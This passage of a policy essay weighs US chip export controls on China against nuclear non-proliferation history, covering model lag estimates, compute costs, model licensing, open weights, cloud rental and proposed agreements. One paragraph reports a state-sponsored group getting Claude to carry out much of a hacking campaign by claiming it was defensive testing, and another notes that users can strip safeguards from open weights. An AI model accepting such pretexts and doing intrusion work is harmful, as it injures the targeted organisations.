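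The American lead over DeepSeek was also larger in practice than on public tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's 2025 models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. SemiAnalysis notes that few people used R1 for paid work. The controls of the time did not stop a capable company from reproducing a known result within months, but we cannot tell from R1 how much faster DeepSeek would have moved with all the chips it wanted.

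### The lag in late 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and released its weights on 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored higher on one widely used index than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November but has not released its weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle a substantial share of the live traffic for V4.1 Flash, which involves running the finished model rather than training it.

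Several groups have measured how far such models trail. Epoch AI and Raschka use indexes that combine many tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of tests, some of which CAISI keeps private. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking and related skills.

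| Models | Tests | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to December 2025 | General index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's choice | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's choice | 2 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General index | 64 days when the weights came out | Raschka |
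| Best open-weight models, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by six months only because they are based on different tests. V4 Pro scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a competition mathematics test (97 per cent against 100) but far below it on a private programming test (44 per cent against 78). Developers can tune their models for public tests, and the questions sometimes leak into training data. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found, across 17 tests, that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

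Some tests are also too easy to separate the best models. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford University's yearly AI Index, which found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models. A gap that small could still represent several months of work if both countries' models score close to the maximum.

Hacking tests show a wider gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. By December, AISI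 found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three newer and better defended networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

The measured lag also depends on the dates chosen. Raschka's 64 days run from 1 September, when Anthropic released a model with the same score, to the day anyone could download K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had the model by 23 October, which cuts the lag to 52 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it lengthens every day until a better open model appears. An average over many months, like Epoch AI's, is therefore more informative than the lag on a single launch day.

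Unreleased models, by contrast, can make the measured lag too short. All these comparisons start from an American model's public release, but as Raschka points out, a laboratory may have reached the same score earlier in private. If it held a model back for three months, a measured lag of three months would actually be six. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have less reason to if they are trying to win customers from the leaders.

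Most of this evidence is consistent with Chinese models trailing American ones by three to eight months in general ability. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months, so the gap has probably narrowed. This evidence doesn't show how large the gap would be without chip controls.

### Falling costs

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. The cost of reaching a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first and about 5-fold a year after two years.

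The falling cost of a given AI capability weakens controls meant to keep that capability from a rival. Suppose some military task needs 10,000 chips today (an invented figure). If the number needed fell 13-fold a year, five chips would be enough after three years. The number would fall more slowly for a country cut off from new chips, because prices also drop when chips improve or sellers accept smaller profits. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost about threefold a year. At that rate the task would still need about 370 of the original chips after three years, but that many are easy to smuggle or rent. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

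The same trend does little to help a rival reach the frontier, because the leaders use the savings too and keep spending more. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Much of a company's compute goes to serving customers, and demand has grown faster than the cost per answer has fallen.

Serving many customers may also improve the models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training on feedback from their users. If he is right, a shortage of chips for running models would also slow Chinese companies' research. Chip controls can therefore limit both how widely China uses advanced AI and how close it gets to the frontier.

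### Licences for the models themselves

A rival can also use an American model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude for hacking by telling it that the work was defensive testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

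In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

The models did not stay off the market for long. Mozilla's August price comparison includes Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and Anthropic released successors in September and November. The order can't have slowed China much in the meantime. Anthropic had already barred Chinese-owned companies from its service in September 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 a few weeks after the order. But allies learned that they could lose access within days. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries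 to keep open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, as insurance.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would require a licence to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would offer simpler licensing for future open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

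The American order stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights never left Anthropic's control, while the Chinese draft would cover transfers of the technology but not foreigners' use of it. If the draft becomes law, the public weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would presumably be exempt, while the weights of Qwen4-Max might need a licence. The exemption reflects the fact that a government cannot recall what it has let people publish, as the United States found with bomb design.

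### Restricting open weights

AISI gives the main reason to restrict open weights, which is that users can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall the model. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 attempted attacks even with its safeguards intact. The developer of a closed model can block a dangerous use when it finds one and suspend the account behind it. It could also keep a rival from studying the weights directly, which contain more information about the model than the answers collected through distillation.

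The case for an American ban on open models was stronger when American open models led. A ban today would withhold models about three months behind what Chinese companies can already download from one another. It would not apply to Moonshot or Alibaba, and it would give the rest of the world more reason to use their models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that China's open strategy reinforces its industrial dominance. Chip controls may have encouraged that strategy, since DW describes Chinese companies turning to open models built on "good enough" technology when they could not get the best chips.

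A ban would also have drawbacks at home. AISI, which warns about the dangers of open weights, lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research among their benefits. Mozilla, which favours open models, reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. That leaves defenders with the lag between closed and open models. If open models match the best closed ones after four to seven months, software companies have about that long to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

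### Restricting cloud access

The argument for restricting rented computing is simpler. A ban on selling a chip achieves much less if the buyer can rent the same chip in Malaysia. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly closes this gap. A cloud provider that must check its customers can also notice a large training run, which customs officers cannot do once a chip is inside China.

Opponents can reply that renting is the safer way to trade with a rival. The chips stay abroad, where their owner can monitor them and switch them off, and the Chinese army cannot move them into its own data centres. The income goes to American companies and their partners, and Chinese customers keep using Nvidia's software instead of helping to improve Huawei's. This argument is weaker for training models than for running them, because a company that has trained a model on rented chips can take the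 weights home and keep them when the lease ends.

A rule aimed at training needs a limit on how much computing a customer can rent. The roughly 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would be a very small order for a leading American company, but DeepSeek V3 was trained on fewer. A limit low enough to cover a lease of that size would also affect many ordinary businesses. A higher limit would restrict only the largest training runs, and each year a Chinese company could train a more capable model without reaching it.

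## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

The nuclear record can help forecast the effects of chip controls only if the two technologies are alike in the ways that cause delay. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, and their views vary widely. Many discuss an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, though most of those also stress that inspectors would find software much harder to monitor than uranium. Baker is more hopeful and thinks that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on chips. Ord draws a bleaker lesson from the Soviet spies, and expects that even with security like that of Los Alamos, the key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

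Hatz thinks that critics who dwell on the differences between nuclear technology and AI miss much of the analogy's value. She finds that nuclear history gives researchers useful concepts, such as deterrence, and examples of what to avoid, and that it makes bold proposals easier to discuss. The technologies don't have to be very similar for these uses, but they do for a forecast of how long a chip ban will delay China, so the differences matter more for that forecast.

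### The two technologies side by side

The last column of the table gives the technology for which each difference should make controls more effective.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Controls should work better on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Nuclear weapons |
| Number of suppliers | 6–59 makers of each listed dual-use item | 1–3 companies at many steps of chipmaking | AI |
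| Civilian demand | Mainly power stations | Almost every industry | Nuclear weapons |
| Ease of copying | Designs are easy to copy, material is not | Trained models are easy to copy, chips are not | Nuclear weapons |
| Detectability | Material is radioactive, but centrifuge plants are easy to hide | Chips are easy to hide, but the largest data centres are not | Neither clearly |
| Fixed or moving target | Fixed: a working bomb | Moving: the best current models | AI, if the aim is to keep a lead |
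| Target state | Mostly smaller powers | China | Nuclear weapons |

Physics sets the minimum amount of fissile material a bomb needs. Nobody knows the minimum compute for a given AI capability, and better methods keep lowering the amount that developers use. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, conclude that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they can enriched uranium. They exaggerate the difference when they add that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Groves counted on the scarcity of good uranium ore in 1945, but within about a year surveyors had found very large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Enriched uranium is scarce mainly because the plants that make it take years to build, and the same is true of advanced chips.

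Chips have far fewer suppliers than nuclear technology. The counts in the table come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University. McGuire says in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that five companies, three of them American, make most advanced chipmaking equipment. Because every advanced chip factory needs American technology, the United States claims the right to license chips made with it anywhere in the world. It first used this method against Huawei in 2020. Horowitz and Kahn call the concentration of suppliers temporary, and over several decades they are probably right.

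Civilian demand makes refusing exports more expensive for AI than for nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in most businesses. A nuclear exporter can also sell a power reactor and hold back the plants that make bomb material. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI has no such dividing line, because a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear line could blur too, as when India used a research reactor to make a bomb. Belfield would control only the most advanced AI chips, which he estimates are about one in 400,000 of all chips. This would leave phones and ordinary computers alone, but it would restrict the chips that earn Nvidia most of its revenue.

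Copying matters more in AI because a copied model is a finished product. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still needed four years to make the plutonium and build the bomb. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than its developer used to train it.

Detection is easier for some parts of each technology than for others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect radioactive material but have no such way to find chips. But a centrifuge plant can pass for an ordinary factory, while the cooling units of a large data centre show up in satellite images. Belfield also describes a way to check where a chip is, by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of less than 80 milliseconds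 proves that the chip is less than 8,000 kilometres away. Nobody can do this with stolen plutonium. It is harder to find out what the chips in a data centre are doing.

Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI's value is a matter of degree. Even a crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while an old AI model is merely worse than a new one. This is a good argument against trying to deny a country AI altogether, but it supports controls that aim only to keep a lead. Chips also go out of date quickly, so Belfield thinks a country can't rely on a stockpile for long. For these reasons, CoCom's controls on Soviet computers are a closer precedent than most of the nuclear cases. The exception is a single dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking, which a rival needs to reach only once.

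The last row of the table counts most against chip controls. Iraq and Libya ran their programmes badly, and South Korea depended heavily on the United States. China has few of these weaknesses. The Soviet Union, Britain and China all got the bomb after other countries refused to help them, and rough estimates of the resulting delay are mostly below two years. That was a short time in a bomb programme, but the best Chinese AI models trail by months, so an extra year would be a large gain for the United States.

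### An agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, thinks regulators should find the choke point, which for bombs is fissile material and for AI is most likely computing power. He also warns against giving up on rules that start out weak. In its early years the Non-Proliferation Treaty was more a signal than a barrier, because France, China and several countries with weapons programmes stayed out. Governments strengthened the system over three decades, prompted by India's test and the discovery of Iraq's programme. The Additional Protocol, added later, gives inspectors more information and faster access in the 140 or so states that accept it.

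Governments may not have three decades to develop controls for AI, but so far the chip rules have changed much faster than the nuclear ones. The United States took a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China, whereas the nuclear suppliers took 18 years after India's test to agree on a list of dual-use goods. This is partly because the United States could act alone, while the nuclear list needed agreement among 27 governments.

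In 2024 Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement based on the treaty's rule that members export nuclear goods only under safeguards. Under his agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that regulate advanced AI and let an international agency check that they do. He would introduce it in four steps:

- Chipmakers and the largest buyers record who owns each chip. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
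- Auditors make random inspections, and the last recorded owner is responsible for any chip that goes missing.
- Manufacturers build in security features, such as the location check or a licence that must be renewed for the chip to keep working.
- Members stop selling the chips to countries that do not comply.

Only a few governments would have to agree at first, because the main suppliers are in so few countries. Belfield argues that China would be better off than under the existing controls, since it could get chips by accepting inspections. He admits that the agreement might look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons.

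The proposal depends on China wanting the chips. That seemed safe to assume in 2024, but China has since apparently held back from buying even the H200. A government that turns down chips offered for a fee is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres to get them. The proposal looks more promising for countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips and have no chip industry like China's.

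### Objections to controlling chips and objections to controlling models

Much of the argument against the nuclear analogy is about trained models and mostly doesn't apply to chip controls. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) distinguishes between controls on chips, controls on powerful models, and controls on algorithms and data.

The objection that AI is easy to copy applies to models and algorithms but not to chips, which are physical goods. Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear approach in general but think governments can limit who trains the most advanced models by limiting access to chips. They consider it nearly impossible to stop a model from spreading once it is released. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the American law that makes new bomb designs secret from the start, which is a nuclear precedent for keeping algorithms secret. The precedent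 is not encouraging, because in the *Progressive* case the government used that law to keep one article out of print for only about six months.

Chip controls face smuggling and China's growing chip industry, and nuclear controls faced similar problems. Pakistan smuggled parts, and India learned to make its own heavy water. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can only buy time, and that governments must decide how to use it. Most of the nuclear cases support the same conclusion, so these problems are a better reason not to expect too much of controls than to reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology.

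The difficulty of defining a forbidden use is a bigger problem for controls on AI models than for controls on chips. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, raised this objection in a debate with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who described it to The Wire China in 2026. A treaty can define a nuclear weapon, but it would be hard to specify which uses of AI are unacceptable. A chip rule avoids much of this problem because officials can measure a chip's speed without knowing what its buyer will do with it.

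Open models can still weaken chip controls indirectly. Horowitz and Kahn point out that if freely available models are good enough for most military work, a country has less need for large numbers of restricted chips. Nuclear export controls did not face this problem, because fissile material had no freely available substitute.

### Denying China chips or working with it

Mallaby supported the chip controls in January 2023. He began to doubt them after DeepSeek's success in 2025, and his doubts grew in 2026, when he spent eight days in China and had about 30 conversations about AI. People there raised AI safety without prompting, which American officials had led him to believe was unlikely. But his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but going faster.

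In the podcast with McGuire, Mallaby argues that in 2022 the United States could have given priority to keeping powerful AI from China or to keeping it from terrorists and rogue states. By choosing to deny China chips, he says, it lost a possible partner in keeping AI from terrorists and rogue states. He wants both countries to ban powerful open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. No other country has its own chips and data centres on the same scale, so he expects the rest to go along in return for access to AI. He told The Wire China that he would not drop the chip controls unilaterally but would consider trading them for such a deal.

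McGuire, who worked on the controls, answers that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than keeping a large American lead. He doubts that China would have cooperated in good faith, because its strategists believe that arms control helped the United States defeat the Soviet Union. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that when the two governments met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. This account could equally support Mallaby, since it suggests the controls were already hindering cooperation.

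McGuire wants much tighter controls and talks limited to safety. He thinks the controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 to 24 months. In his view, China would then want limits on American AI, and would keep to a deal because it feared the United States would catch it cheating.

During the Cold War, the United States both restricted exports to the Soviet Union and worked with it to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which doesn't support Mallaby's view that it had to choose. CoCom's restrictions lasted from 1949 until after the Soviet collapse, and in those years the superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and founded the suppliers' group together. They restrained other countries while refusing to help each other, but did much less to restrain themselves. Robichaud notes that they still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

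The Soviet Union already had its own bombs and could make more without American parts. China still wants better chips than it can make, so it has more reason than the Soviet Union did to suspect that a joint agreement would keep it in an inferior position.

McGuire's claim that a wider lead would bring China to negotiate has less support. The United States never had a greater lead than in 1946, when it alone had the bomb and proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Stalin had already responded to Hiroshima with a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could badly hurt the other.

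McGuire himself observes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and signed two agreements the next year. This suggests that shared fear did more to produce agreement than American superiority did, though a crisis is too dangerous to rely on. He also notes that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. The delay is a reason for patience, but China's eventual accession shows that it can come to accept rules it first rejected.

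Events in late 2026 suggest that some cooperation is possible while the controls stay in place. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to the channel in September. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The dispute over chips remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Both promises require little of either country, so they are weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own models.

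Sharing safety methods would also have few drawbacks. The United States helped the Soviet Union with permissive action links, electronic locks that stop a thief or rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States and China would both gain from sharing AI safety tests, and that future advances in testing may well come from China. But Ding, drawing on nuclear history in a study that Hatz reviews, cautions that sharing a more complex safety technology requires more trust and requires each side to reveal more.

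A ban on open models would be harder to agree on. Mallaby compares it to the superpowers' joint effort to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, but the best open models are Chinese, so a ban would restrict China itself. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they make the chip controls less effective. China would therefore want something substantial in return, most obviously chips, which McGuire would refuse to give.

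China might restrict its models for its own reasons. Mallaby thinks it may decide that powerful hacking models threaten its own networks, but he worries that it could ban them at home and still let foreigners download them. But Hsu's *China's AI Has Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* cites reports that Chinese officials have met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to some of the companies' most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If China imposes those limits, the United States could get part of what Mallaby wants without giving up any chip controls.
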